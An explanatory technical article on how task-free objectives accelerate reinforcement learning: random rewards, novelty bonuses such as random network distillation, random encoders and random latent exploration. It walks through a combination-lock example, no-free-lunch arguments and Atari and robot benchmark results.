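# Why objectives with no task information can still accelerate reinforcement learning

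## What it means for an objective to carry no task information

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a designer attaches to the outcomes that matter, such as scoring points in a video game or pushing a block to its target with a robot arm. Researchers use the method to train game players, robot controllers and, more recently, language models. They have noticed that an agent often learns the designer's task faster when it also pursues a second objective calculated without any information about the task, such as a randomly generated reward or a reward for reaching unfamiliar places.

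At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of every piece on a board. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero. The dynamics are the rules that determine which states can follow which actions. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives each state either one action or a set of probabilities over actions. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes this setup in the usual way, as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

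Agents usually discount the future. A reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its face value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the value function gives the expected discounted sum from each state under a given policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from s.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates this with a column of three squares, where entering the goal below the lowest square gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best attainable value is 1 in the square next to the goal, 0.9 in the middle square and 0.81 in the top one, so an agent that knows these values only has to move towards the larger one. At γ = 0, only the square next to the goal has a nonzero value. At γ = 1, all three squares have a value of 1, so the agent can't use the values to choose a direction.

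The agent has to learn such values from rewards it has received, but many tasks have sparse reward, which is zero for almost every state and action. Until the agent stumbles on the goal, it has nothing to learn from, so it must explore by trying actions whose value it does not yet know. The common default is ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action that currently looks best. Murphy notes that this method tends to "dither", with the agent continually changing course. Sample efficiency measures how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Here, "faster" means more sample-efficient, not less computing time.

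### What counts as task-free

An environment without its reward function still has states, actions, dynamics, a discount and starting conditions. *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) calls this a controlled Markov process. A task-free objective is a training signal that the agent can compute from its experience of that process, its own internal state and some random numbers. The calculation does not use the task reward, which defines the task on which evaluators finally judge the agent. A simple test is to change the task reward while holding a sequence of states and actions fixed; a task-free signal keeps the same value. The agent may also receive the task reward, and often trains on a weighted sum of the two.

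Reward shaping, in the sense of rewarding a robot for being near the ball, fails this test in spirit, because the designer has used knowledge of the task to write the extra reward. Less obviously, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that merely telling an agent when an episode has ended can reveal the task, since a reward of +1 for every step survived is enough for a high score in the Atari game Breakout. They removed the signal from their experiments for that reason. The weight on the extra objective can also carry task information if the experimenter chooses it by looking at task scores.

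### Four kinds of signal

White-noise rewards carry the least task information. At every step the agent receives a newly drawn random number, regardless of its state or actions. If the draws average zero, the expected return of every policy is unchanged, so the noise cannot favour one behaviour over another. It can still affect learning. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) add Gaussian noise to the task reward and shrink it as training goes on. They show that, in a single network update, the noise increases the spread of the outputs without changing their expected mean, and they argue that this makes the policy try more varied actions. On a sparse-reward task with a simulated hand and a block, the standard algorithm SAC reached a final average return of 0.30 without the noise and 68.33 with it.

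*Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mahankali, Hong et al., 2024) takes nearly the opposite view, that a reward that ignores what the agent observes is just noise and does not help exploration. The two positions are closer than they sound. Noise can move a policy out of a bad habit, such as SAC's on the hand task, where it evidently achieved nothing. But noise doesn't direct the policy toward any goal, and Ma and colleagues concede that their method struggles when rewards are extremely sparse or the task is extremely long.

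A random reward function still gives the agent a destination. Mahankali and colleagues compute theirs as φ(s)·z, where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state and z is a random vector that stays fixed for a whole episode. The high-reward states are arbitrary, but they give the same reward on every visit during that episode, so the agent can learn a route to them and will pass through other states on the way.

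Novelty rewards depend on what the agent has already seen. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) defines one as minus the logarithm of a state's share of all visits so far. A state that accounts for half the visits earns a reward of about 0.7, and one that accounts for a thousandth earns about 6.9. Other versions reward errors in predicting the next observation or, in random network distillation, the output of a fixed random network. All of these rewards shrink as the agent becomes familiar with a place, at least where there is something to learn. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) points out that because such a signal can depend on the agent's entire history, the same state can earn different rewards at different times, so adding the signal to the task reward generally doesn't give a valid reward function for the original decision process.

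Control-based rewards depend on how much the agent's actions affect what happens next. The usual measure is empowerment, the maximum information that the agent's actions can carry about its future states. An agent with two actions has one bit of one-step empowerment if they lead with certainty to different states, and zero if they lead to the same state. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) contrasts this with curiosity proper, which rewards observations that improve a model of the environment. Empowerment rewards reaching regions the policy can control, and a region can remain highly controllable long after the agent has learned everything about it.

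Any of these signals might help by improving the agent's data, its internal features or its starting policy. Better data means that the agent reaches rewarding states sooner, so it has rewards to learn from. Features improve when the network, while learning the extra objective, builds representations of states that are also useful for the task. A better starting policy means that the agent already has some of the skills it needs. For example, a robot may already be able to walk when it starts training to reach a particular place.

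Experiments easily conflate learning representations with learning behaviour. *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that train before any task reward appears, separates the two and focuses mostly on behaviour. But *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) describes a common procedure that uses data from the task-free phase to pre-train the policy, the value estimator and the image encoder together, so a higher final score could be due to any of them.

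### A lock with twenty steps

The data route is easiest to see in a small example. A combination lock has 20 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions is correct and moves the agent to the next state, and the other sends it back to the start. The correct action in the 20th state opens the lock and gives the only reward.

Suppose the agent acts at random. To get k correct actions in a row, it must first get k − 1 and then take one more action, which half the time is wrong and sends it back to the start. The expected number of actions is therefore E(k) = 2E(k − 1) + 2. Since E(0) = 0, this gives E(k) = 2^(k+1) − 2, or 2,097,150 actions for 20 steps.

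Now suppose the agent remembers what each action did. It takes an untested action whenever its current state has one, and otherwise takes the action that did not send it back, so it can make each mistake only once. A mistake in state i ends a run of i actions, so all 20 possible mistakes take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 actions, and the successful run takes 20 more. The agent therefore opens the lock in at most 230 actions, roughly nine thousand times fewer than random play needs on average, without seeing any reward until the lock opens.

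*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) analyses a similar lock in which a wrong action ends the episode. Exploration that does not adapt to what the agent has found needs on the order of 2^H episodes for a lock of length H. With methods that add bonuses for poorly known actions, the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with H.

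Neural networks cannot keep such exact records, but a novelty bonus has a similar effect on them. In *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021), the standard algorithm PPO with a random-network bonus solved locks of length 5 and 10. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) used a harder lock, in which actions had the opposite effect a tenth of the time. At the longer lengths, PPO collected a reward only with the bonus, and only after many episodes.

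Not every task-free objective would help. One-step empowerment is exactly one bit in every state of the 20-step lock, since the two actions always lead to two different outcomes, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer state 19 to state 1. The lock is a worst case, designed so that random play does badly. Foster and Rakhlin say it remains unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, and in which domains.

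### Where the information could come from

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to cast doubt on the idea that an objective with no task information can help. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, states the central theorem for search, which is that every algorithm performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Whatever an algorithm gains over random search on some problems, it loses on the others. In reinforcement learning, the unknown is where the rewards are. If rewards were assigned without regard to the environment's structure, knowing that a state is novel, controllable, or favoured by some random function would not help predict whether it is rewarded. No task-free objective could then help, on average, in choosing where to look next.

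Wolpert's theorem counts only new points, so an algorithm can return to an old one without penalty, whereas a real agent uses up a step each time. Suppose the lock's reward is equally likely to be on any of its 40 combinations of state and action. An agent that has tried k of them has found the reward with probability k/40, whatever order it tried them in. But the agent that keeps records tries all 40 in 230 actions, while random play takes about two million on average just to reach the last correct one. The record-keeping agent's whole advantage is that it reaches untried combinations in fewer actions, and for that it needs to know where each action leads and that it will lead there again. Gupta and colleagues make this argument in general form. In their version, the regularity "with which we pay for our lunch" is the assumption that the dynamics stay the same from task to task.

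Real tasks almost certainly have more structure than objectives drawn uniformly at random. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for the basic theorem. When all problems in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if every reshuffling of a problem's values among its points yields another problem in the set. Problem classes that matter in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

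Even in a non-uniform world, a sensible-looking objective can fail to help. Wolpert stresses that non-uniformity does not by itself favour any particular algorithm; the algorithm has to match the way in which the world is non-uniform. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that giving simpler problems more weight does make some algorithms better than others, but only by a small margin. This is because needle-in-a-haystack problems, which can include tasks with sparse rewards, are simple to describe but still take about as many probes as there are points.

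So any gain from a task-free objective must draw on information from somewhere else. One possible source is the environment's dynamics, as in the lock. Another is the network's architecture, since even an untrained image network tends to treat similar pictures similarly. The environment's designer may have put rewards where a curious or persistent agent would end up anyway, as Burda and colleagues suspect of video games. Someone may have selected the data with the task in mind. A language model retains what it learned in pretraining, so a random reward might only bring out an ability it already had. The optimiser, the procedure that turns rewards into changes in the network, also has biases that can push behaviour in a consistent direction even when the reward does not.

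Experiments can distinguish some of these sources of benefit. If a benefit comes from the environment's dynamics, it should persist when the goal changes but the environment stays the same. If it comes from pretraining, it should vary between models trained with the same random reward. If it comes from where the designer placed the rewards, it should disappear when an experimenter moves them.

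## Novelty bonuses computed from random networks

The record-keeping agent in the twenty-step lock remembered everything it had tried. The simplest numerical version of such a record is n(s), the number of visits to state s. A common exploration bonus, added to the task reward, is 1/√n(s). The bonus is 1 on the first visit to a state, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. It uses a square root because the error in an average of n noisy measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the bonus decreases in proportion to how much the agent still has to learn about the state.

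Counting visits only works if states recur. Atari agents usually receive the screen as a grid of 84 × 84 grey pixels, and moving one enemy by one pixel makes a different grid. Nearly every count would be 0 or 1, so nearly every frame would look equally new. In continuous spaces, such as the joint angles of a robot, the chance of visiting exactly the same state twice can be zero, as Radji and Maillard (2026) point out in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent therefore needs a measure of familiarity that carries over from one state to similar ones. An early solution, the pseudo-count, is calculated by fitting a probability model to the frames seen so far and measuring how much its estimate for a frame changes after training on that frame. Such models are hard to fit to images and to run at scale.

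### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the probability model with two neural networks. Both turn a frame into a list of numbers. The target network f keeps its random starting weights for the whole run. The predictor network f̂ trains on the frames the agent encounters, and learns to reproduce the target's output. The bonus for reaching a frame s is the squared error:

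i(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖².

The target's outputs are arbitrary, but the predictor can learn to match them only from frames it has seen, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar frame. The method is called random network distillation (RND) because "distillation" is the usual term for training one network to copy another.

A run begins with a short period of random play, which gives a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel. The program then subtracts each pixel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and clips the result to between −5 and 5 before passing it to the two networks. This scaling matters more than it usually does in deep learning, because the target network can't adapt to its inputs. If the frames were badly scaled, the target's output would hardly vary, and the predictor would have almost nothing to learn.

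In the standard setting, each training iteration begins with 128 copies of the game playing 128 steps each under the current policy. The program computes the predictor's error on every new frame and divides it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns, which keeps the bonus on a similar scale across games. PPO then updates the policy using both rewards, and the predictor trains on about a quarter of the same frames. Training it on all of them might make the bonus fade before the policy has learned from it.

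The agent estimates the value of the task reward and the bonus with separate outputs ("heads") and adds them: V = V_E + V_I. This works because a return is a sum of rewards. Separate estimates also let the designer treat the end of a game differently for each reward. The task return stops at "game over", while the bonus return continues into the next game, where there is still novelty to find. If the bonus return stopped too, an agent that failed a risky jump towards an unseen room would lose all future novelty bonuses, and training would make it too cautious. If the task return continued, the agent could exploit it by repeatedly collecting an easy reward near the start and dying.

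Separate heads also allow separate discount factors. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, raising the task discount from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising the bonus discount as well made it worse. The extra head did not help by itself, since a single head did slightly better than two when both returns stopped at "game over".

### Why the error falls with familiarity

In a toy example, a state is a pair of numbers (x, y), the target computes 3x − 2y, and the predictor initially outputs zero everywhere. The squared error is 9 at (1, 0) and 4 at (0, 1). If the agent visits (1, 0) repeatedly and each visit halves the gap between the predictor's output and the target's, the error there falls to 2.25, then to 0.56, and is below 0.00001 after ten visits. At (0, 1) it is still 4, because the predictor has learned nothing about y. At (1, 0.1), an unvisited state similar to (1,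 0), the error has dropped from 7.84 to about 0.04.

With neural networks it is harder to say in advance which inputs count as similar, so Burda and colleagues ran a test on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a few examples of another digit, keeping the total number of pictures constant, and then measured its error on new pictures of the rarer digit. The error fell as the number of examples of that digit in the training set rose.

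In the same experiment on digits, ordinary gradient descent did not turn the predictor into an exact copy of the target, although this is possible in principle because the target network is itself a possible predictor. An exact copy would be right about every frame, so the bonus would vanish even in rooms the agent had never entered. The result is empirical, and nothing guarantees it. RND needs a predictor that generalises moderately, because with no generalisation at all, every frame would keep earning a bonus as if it were new. So the random target carries no information about the environment, but the network's architecture and training procedure provide a rough measure of which frames are alike.

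RND also has a statistical interpretation. Ian Osband and colleagues had proposed measuring uncertainty with an ensemble in which each member is the sum of a trained network and a fixed random one, known as a randomised prior. Where there are data, the trained network learns to correct the random one, so the members' outputs agree. Elsewhere the outputs differ, and their spread estimates the ensemble's uncertainty. If every correct output in the data is zero, the trained network has to cancel the random one, which amounts to copying it with the sign reversed. On this reading, each number in RND's output acts as one member of an ensemble, and the squared error estimates the ensemble's uncertainty about a function that is zero everywhere.

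Osband's argument for ensembles relies on an analogy with Bayesian linear regression. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) studies this connection in the limit of infinitely wide networks. In that limit, the function describing how training on one input changes the output at another stays constant throughout training, which makes exact results possible. In networks of ordinary width, the function is only approximately constant.

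### The noisy television

Before RND, the usual bonus of this type was the error in predicting the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. This dynamics-error bonus has a well-known weakness. If the environment contains a television showing static, no amount of training will let the agent predict the next picture, so the error never falls and the agent keeps watching.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error:

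- The predictor has seen few similar examples.
- The thing it is predicting is random.
- The predictor lacks necessary information, or is too limited to represent the answer.
- Training fails to find the best predictor available.

Prediction error indicates novelty only when it comes from a shortage of training examples. RND removes randomness as a cause of error, because the target always gives the same output for the same frame. It also removes missing information and limited capacity, because the predictor sees the same frame as the target and can have an architecture able to represent the target. Training failures can still cause error. RND's protection against televisions is also limited. If the set has a few dozen channels, the predictor will learn them all and the bonus will fade, but a set that kept producing pictures unlike any before could keep the bonus high. An older remedy is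 to reward improvement in the predictions instead of their error, but this takes a lot of computation.

In their curiosity study earlier in 2018, Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, built in the Unity game engine. The agent starts in the room furthest from the goal and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. PPO trained on the task reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. With a dynamics-error bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time, whether the next-view features it predicted came from a fixed random network or from one trained to guess which action linked two views.

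This directly demonstrates that a task-free objective can help by improving the agent's data. However, the goal is in the furthest room, which an agent that keeps looking for new places would eventually reach anyway.

The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of feature, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. Both bonuses were errors in predicting the environment's dynamics, so the experiment did not test RND.

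Atari experiments had an unintended source of noise similar to the television. The emulator repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the dynamics-error bonus went back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it could never predict whether one more step would take it across, so its bonus stayed high.

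### Six hard Atari games

The main test of RND used Atari games in which rewards are rare. Montezuma's Revenge was the most notorious. Its first level is a pyramid of 24 rooms full of traps, keys and locked doors, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Burda and colleagues compared RND with plain PPO and with a dynamics-error bonus that kept the rest of their method unchanged. These were the final average scores in 2018:

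| Game | RND | PPO alone | Dynamics error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

RND improved results greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. It gave no consistent advantage in Gravitar and none in Solaris, and it earned no positive reward in Pitfall!. Even in Private Eye, it scored well below the 15,806 that an earlier agent reached with pseudo-counts. RND was far more sample-efficient than PPO in the games where it helped, but most of the runs still lasted 1.97 billion frames, which is more than a year of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

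An agent trained only on the bonus, with no task reward, consistently found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21 of the 24. Four of the five runs in the best setting reached a top score of 6,700, although the score played no part in their training. The agent needs keys to enter new rooms, and the game also awards points for picking them up. The scores then fluctuated because the agent had no reason to repeat something that was no longer new.

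In Montezuma's Revenge, even a random agent leaves the first room once every few million steps, and several ordinary algorithms reliably score about 2,500, much like PPO in the table. The bonus helps agents get past that score. Results also vary a lot between runs. When the team repeated its best setting with ten new random seeds, the average differed greatly from that of the original five. The team attributed this mostly to early either-or choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room, though it had also changed the code in between.

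*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) raised a more serious challenge. It tested different bonuses with the same learning algorithm, a strong value-based agent named Rainbow. Recently developed bonuses brought no significant improvement in Montezuma's Revenge or in the wider set of hard games. In games where exploration is easy, bonuses could do worse than ε-greedy exploration. Some of the progress credited to new bonuses therefore probably came from the algorithms and the amount of training used with them. Scale seems to have been one factor, since running 1,024 games in parallel in the RND experiments raised the average score in Montezuma's Revenge to 10,070.

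### Random encoders and state entropy

Most of RND's problems come from its predictor, because the predictor's errors depend on how training goes. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (Seo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces RE3, a method without a predictor. RE3 trains the agent to maximise the entropy of the states it visits, which is highest when visits are spread evenly over all the states it can reach.

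Measuring entropy directly would again require a probability model of images. RE3 looks instead at how far apart the visited states are. A random, untrained convolutional network, the encoder, turns each observation into a short list of numbers y, and the program stores these lists in memory. The bonus for an observation depends on the distance from its list to the k-th nearest one, y′, with k = 3 in the robot experiments:

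r = log(‖y − y′‖ + 1).

The bonus is 0 at a distance of 0 and about 2.3 at a distance of 9. The encoder never changes, so the distance between any two given observations stays the same throughout training. The bonus still shrinks as the agent reaches new states between those it has already visited.

An untrained convolutional network produces similar outputs for similar images because it applies the same small filters across each image. For a simulated one-legged robot, an observation's nearest neighbours under the random encoder mostly showed the robot in a similar pose.

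RE3 achieved an average return of 601.6 on a task that rewards a simulated cheetah only sparsely for running, while the underlying algorithm failed without it. In a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a square, RE3 averaged 0.49 after 2.4 million steps. A dynamics-error bonus averaged 0.20, and RND made no progress. For all three methods, the team chose the bonus weight based on results in the grid world, so the choice used some task information.

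On the robot tasks, agents learned faster with the random encoder than with encoders trained on their own observations or with one trained beforehand on a large collection of photographs. Seo and colleagues attribute the first result to the random encoder's stability, since the distances it produces stay fixed during training. They suspect the encoder trained on photographs did worse because photographs look too different from simulated robots. They still expect suitable pre-trained encoders to do better in visually complex settings.

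### Making the error behave like a count

The toy example above had two faults that also affect real RND. Before any visits, the bonus was 9 at one state and 4 at the other, although both were completely new. After ten visits it was almost zero, so the agent could no longer distinguish a state it had seen ten times from one it had seen a thousand times. A count-based bonus would still have been 0.32 after ten visits and 0.03 after a thousand. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024) call both faults bonus inconsistency in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*.

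One fix is to make the prediction target deliberately noisy. The simplest version of this idea is an earlier method, the Coin Flip Network. Each time the agent visits a state, the program tosses a coin and trains the predictor on a target of +1 or −1. The predictor's best output is the average of the tosses so far. After n visits, the expected square of that average is exactly 1/n, so the network in effect stores a visit count and can extend it to similar states.

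Distributional RND replaces the coin with N fixed random networks and picks one of their outputs as the answer on each visit. Say that these outputs have mean μ and variance σ² at a given state. The average of n draws, f, then satisfies E[f²] = μ² + σ²/n, which means that

(f² − μ²)/σ²

is an estimate of 1/n. Its square root gives the familiar count bonus. The method adds a second term, the squared distance between f and μ, which is more reliable when n is small.

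On small artificial datasets, the new bonus was much closer to uniform than RND's before training and about half as far from 1/√n after training (a divergence of 0.048 against 0.095). When Yang and colleagues combined it with PPO, the agent learned faster than with RND and finished with higher scores in Montezuma's Revenge, Gravitar and Venture. Their theory supports only a modest reduction in the unevenness of the starting bonuses. For linear networks, it predicts that the gap between the bonuses of two unvisited states is proportional to 1 + 1/N, where N is the number of targets, so even an unlimited number would only halve the gap.

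Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, instead draw the predictor's target from a normal distribution whose mean comes from one fixed random network. The bonus is the squared distance between the predictor's output and that mean, so unlike f² − μ², it can't be negative. It is roughly σ²/n, where n is the visit count, plus a term for how far the predictor still is from its best possible fit. With σ set to zero, the method becomes ordinary RND.

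In Montezuma's Revenge this version scored 8,238.5, against 6,828.5 for distributional RND and 5,494.3 for RND. It also led in Private Eye but came second to distributional RND in Gravitar, with 3,342 against 3,875. RND had already reached 8,152 in the 2018 table for Montezuma's Revenge, which makes the new result look like less of an advance. PPO scored 2,497 in the old experiments and 0 in the new ones, so the two teams evidently trained under different conditions, and the ranking applies only to the methods as Fang and colleagues ran them. They also report a standard error of 0.0 for several of the competing averages, which is hard to believe for a game this erratic.

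Radji and Maillard avoid training a network for the bonus altogether. They describe each state by 1,024 random cosine waves, φ(s), and keep a running matrix A, which starts as λ times the identity matrix and gains φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ for each recorded visit. The bonus is

½ log(1 + φ(s)ᵀA⁻¹φ(s)).

This approximates information gain, meaning how much a measurement at s would reduce uncertainty about an unknown smooth function. If every state has its own feature, the matrix holds the visit counts, and with λ = 1 the bonus for a state visited n times is ½ log(1 + 1/(n + 1)), which is 0.35 for a new state and 0.005 after 99 visits. The actual cosine waves overlap, so a visit to one state also lowers the bonus of its neighbours.

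The program records only about 6% of the states, to keep the bonus from disappearing too soon. In 32 runs per task on control problems, mazes and miniature Atari games, the method was competitive with RND and never failed badly. VIME, an older information-gain method, did well on some of the simulated walking robots but was erratic elsewhere. The paper leaves tests on large images to future work, so we don't know whether the method would work on Montezuma's Revenge.

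### Where these games stand now

Points in Montezuma's Revenge have become a doubtful measure of exploration. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a bug in a room with a torch and a rolling skull. If an agent carrying a key jumps left from the rope and hits the skull's platform, it loses the key but collects a reward. The key in the first room eventually reappears, so the agent can fetch it and repeat this indefinitely without seeing anything new.

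Plain counting can also do very well if someone defines the states by hand. Go-Explore, a method that remembers the places it has reached and returns to them before exploring further, used domain knowledge to solve the first level within 57.6 million frames. *TopoExplore* (2026) uses this figure as its benchmark. Go-Explore groups frames into cells by level, room, keys held and coarse position. Counting works again because cells recur even though frames don't. But defining these cells requires knowing that rooms and keys matter, which is task information that RND doesn't need.

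*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, which has the best results in several of these games among agents that learn from a single running copy of the game. Wayfarer learns which features of the game change slowly and trains ten skills, each rewarded for pushing one such feature up or down. These rewards don't use the game's score. After 200 million frames, about a tenth of RND's training, Wayfarer averaged 4,187 in Montezuma's Revenge, 34,418 in Private Eye and 1,619 in Venture. Rainbow, which has no such skills, scored 40, 160 and 0. In a separate test on ten games at 100 million frames, Wayfarer's median score relative to humans was 2.5 times that of a version without the skills, though its mean was only 1.2 times as high.

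Agents still score far below human level on Solaris. The best agent in the comparison, DreamerV3, averaged 5,829, against 12,327 for the human reference. In Pitfall!, Wayfarer had skills for crossing a deadly puddle and leaping over holes a fifth of the way through training. It still finished with an average return of −3, and no agent in the comparison achieved a positive return.

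## Random rewards as temporary goals

A novelty bonus requires a record of where the agent has been, such as a table of visit counts or a trained predictor. A random reward function can take the agent far from its starting point without such a record, because the agent keeps heading for the same place for many steps.

### Wandering and committing

An agent that starts at the closed end of a corridor 50 squares long and picks a random direction at every step needs about 2,500 steps on average to reach the far end. Its steps mostly cancel out, so its typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps. An agent that keeps to one randomly chosen direction for the whole episode arrives in 50 steps if it picks the open direction, which it does half the time. Standard exploration resembles the first agent, since PPO samples every action separately from the policy's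 probabilities and an ε-greedy agent decides afresh at each step whether to act at random.

The same contrast appears in neural networks before any training. Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, studied a toy world in which each action is a small displacement. An untrained policy network moves the agent in nearly a straight line, because the network gives similar outputs at nearby positions. If the first action is c, then after t steps the agent's distance from the straight path ct is at most

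½ δ L_a L_π t²,

where δ is the longest possible step, L_a measures how strongly a change of action changes the next state, and L_π measures how quickly the network's output changes from place to place. Because of the t², the path is close to straight only for a short time. If the program draws a new network at every step, the agent diffuses instead.

Straight paths also have drawbacks. A fixed policy follows the same path in every episode that starts at the same point. When Adamczyk added a barrier with a narrow passage, the straight paths often missed the passage, while the diffusing agent got through slowly. Using one network for the first part of the run and a new one at every step after that worked better than either method. So an agent that has to explore several rooms should change its goal from time to time and also learn to get around the walls.

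### Random Latent Exploration

Mahankali and colleagues designed Random Latent Exploration (RLE) to do this. For each episode, the program draws a new z and adds λF(s,z) to the task reward, where λ is a weight and F(s,z) = φ(s)·z is the random reward described in the first section. In RLE, φ is a neural network. The policy and the value function both take z as an extra input, so the value function becomes

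V(s,z) = E[Σ γᵗ(R(sₜ,aₜ) + λF(sₜ₊₁,z))],

where R is the task reward. An ordinary algorithm, PPO in these experiments, then trains both networks on the combined reward.

If φ(s) were the agent's position relative to the centre of a room, z = (1, 0) would reward the agent for being on the right and z = (0, −1) for being at the bottom. When φ is a neural network, the map of rewards is less regular, but the architecture still tends to give neighbouring states similar rewards. The agent therefore has a region to aim for rather than isolated points, and it can learn a route there because the environment's dynamics are stable.

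The agent needs to know z because the random rewards cancel out over many episodes. The draws of z average zero, so the average of φ(s)·z is zero in every state, and an agent that cannot observe z has nothing lasting to learn from the random reward. If the agent does observe z, it may learn the more general skill of reaching states where the current z gives high reward, and use that skill when z changes.

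The goal can change within an episode. On Atari, the program also draws a new z if the agent survives for 1,280 steps with the old one. It draws a new one every 128 steps in the grid experiment below and every 16 steps with the simulated robots.

### Grids, games and robots

The grid has 50 × 50 squares, divided into four rooms that connect only through openings one square wide. The agent starts in the top-right corner and trains for 2.5 million steps with no task reward. PPO mostly stayed around the first room. RND often got beyond it, as did NoisyNet, which explores by adding noise to the network's weights. RLE spread its visits across all four rooms.

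In a second version, the bottom-left corner gave a reward of 1. Over five random seeds, RLE and NoisyNet both averaged 0.6, while RND and PPO averaged 0. Random goals were therefore no better than noisy weights at finding this reward, even though they covered more of the grid.

Mahankali and colleagues also made the observations random inside a 2 × 2 patch, as a small version of the noisy television. The RLE agent found the patch and went on exploring elsewhere. This makes sense because its reward doesn't depend on error in predicting the next observation.

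The larger test covered 57 Atari games, with five seeds each and 40 million frames per run. The team rescaled each score so that random play was 0 and human play was 1, then took the interquartile mean, which ignores the top and bottom quarters of the results. RLE had a higher interquartile mean than PPO, NoisyNet and RND. It was also more likely than not to beat each of them on a randomly chosen game, with every confidence interval entirely above one half. RND and NoisyNet were each less likely than not to beat PPO. On a related measure that caps each score at human level, RLE needed about half as much training as PPO to reach the same result.

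By the final averages, RLE beat PPO in about 40 of the 57 games, sometimes by a hair. Its big gains came in games such as Video Pinball (84,826 against 32,654) and Road Runner (53,920 against 30,354). In five of the games that the previous section used as tests of hard exploration, the picture is quite different:

| Game | RLE | PPO | RND | NoisyNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 79 | 2,077 | 4,407 | 0 |
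| Pitfall! | −58 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 98 | 98 | 87 | 96 |
| Solaris | 2,204 | 2,203 | 1,207 | 2,585 |
| Venture | 783 | 401 | 969 | 0 |

RLE clearly improved on PPO only in Venture. It almost completely failed in Montezuma's Revenge, although Mahankali and colleagues trained all the methods at least five times as long on that game as on the others. They acknowledge the failure and suggest that the game still needs a novelty bonus.

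This is probably because random goals don't depend on what the agent has already seen. For almost any z, some states in the first room give high reward, and the agent can collect it at every step by staying near them. The random reward gives the agent no extra reason to enter the next room, whereas a novelty bonus fades in the first room and stays high in the next. Mahankali and colleagues propose choosing z to favour goals the agent has not yet explored, which would bring back some of the record-keeping that RLE avoids.

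The comparison with PPO is also flawed because, on Atari, RLE used a learning rate three times as high and a task discount of 0.999 instead of 0.99. Burda and colleagues had found that the same discount change greatly improved RND's score in Montezuma's Revenge, so the settings may explain part of RLE's advantage over PPO in other games. The comparison with RND is somewhat fairer because RND also used the higher discount.

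On nine robot tasks in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs thousands of copies of a robot at once, RLE was again more likely than not to beat both PPO and RND. Its gains over PPO were largest on two tasks where a robot hand must turn an object to a target position. But RLE's interquartile mean score only matched RND's, and its value network was larger than PPO's. Because RLE drew a new z every 16 steps, these results provide little evidence about commitment over a whole episode.

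### What the ablations remove

To test whether performance depends on the agent seeing z, Mahankali and colleagues ran an ablation that hid z from the policy and the value function but kept the random rewards. Performance in Venture dropped. They attribute the drop to less varied behaviour, since a policy that can't see z can't respond when the goal changes.

An ablation in Isaac Gym replaced φ(s)·z with a new draw from a normal distribution at every step, independent of the state. Returns were much lower than RLE's on a large majority of the tasks. Both ablations keep the signal random but break its link to a place the agent can learn to reach. Together they are good evidence that RLE's benefit does not come from randomness alone.

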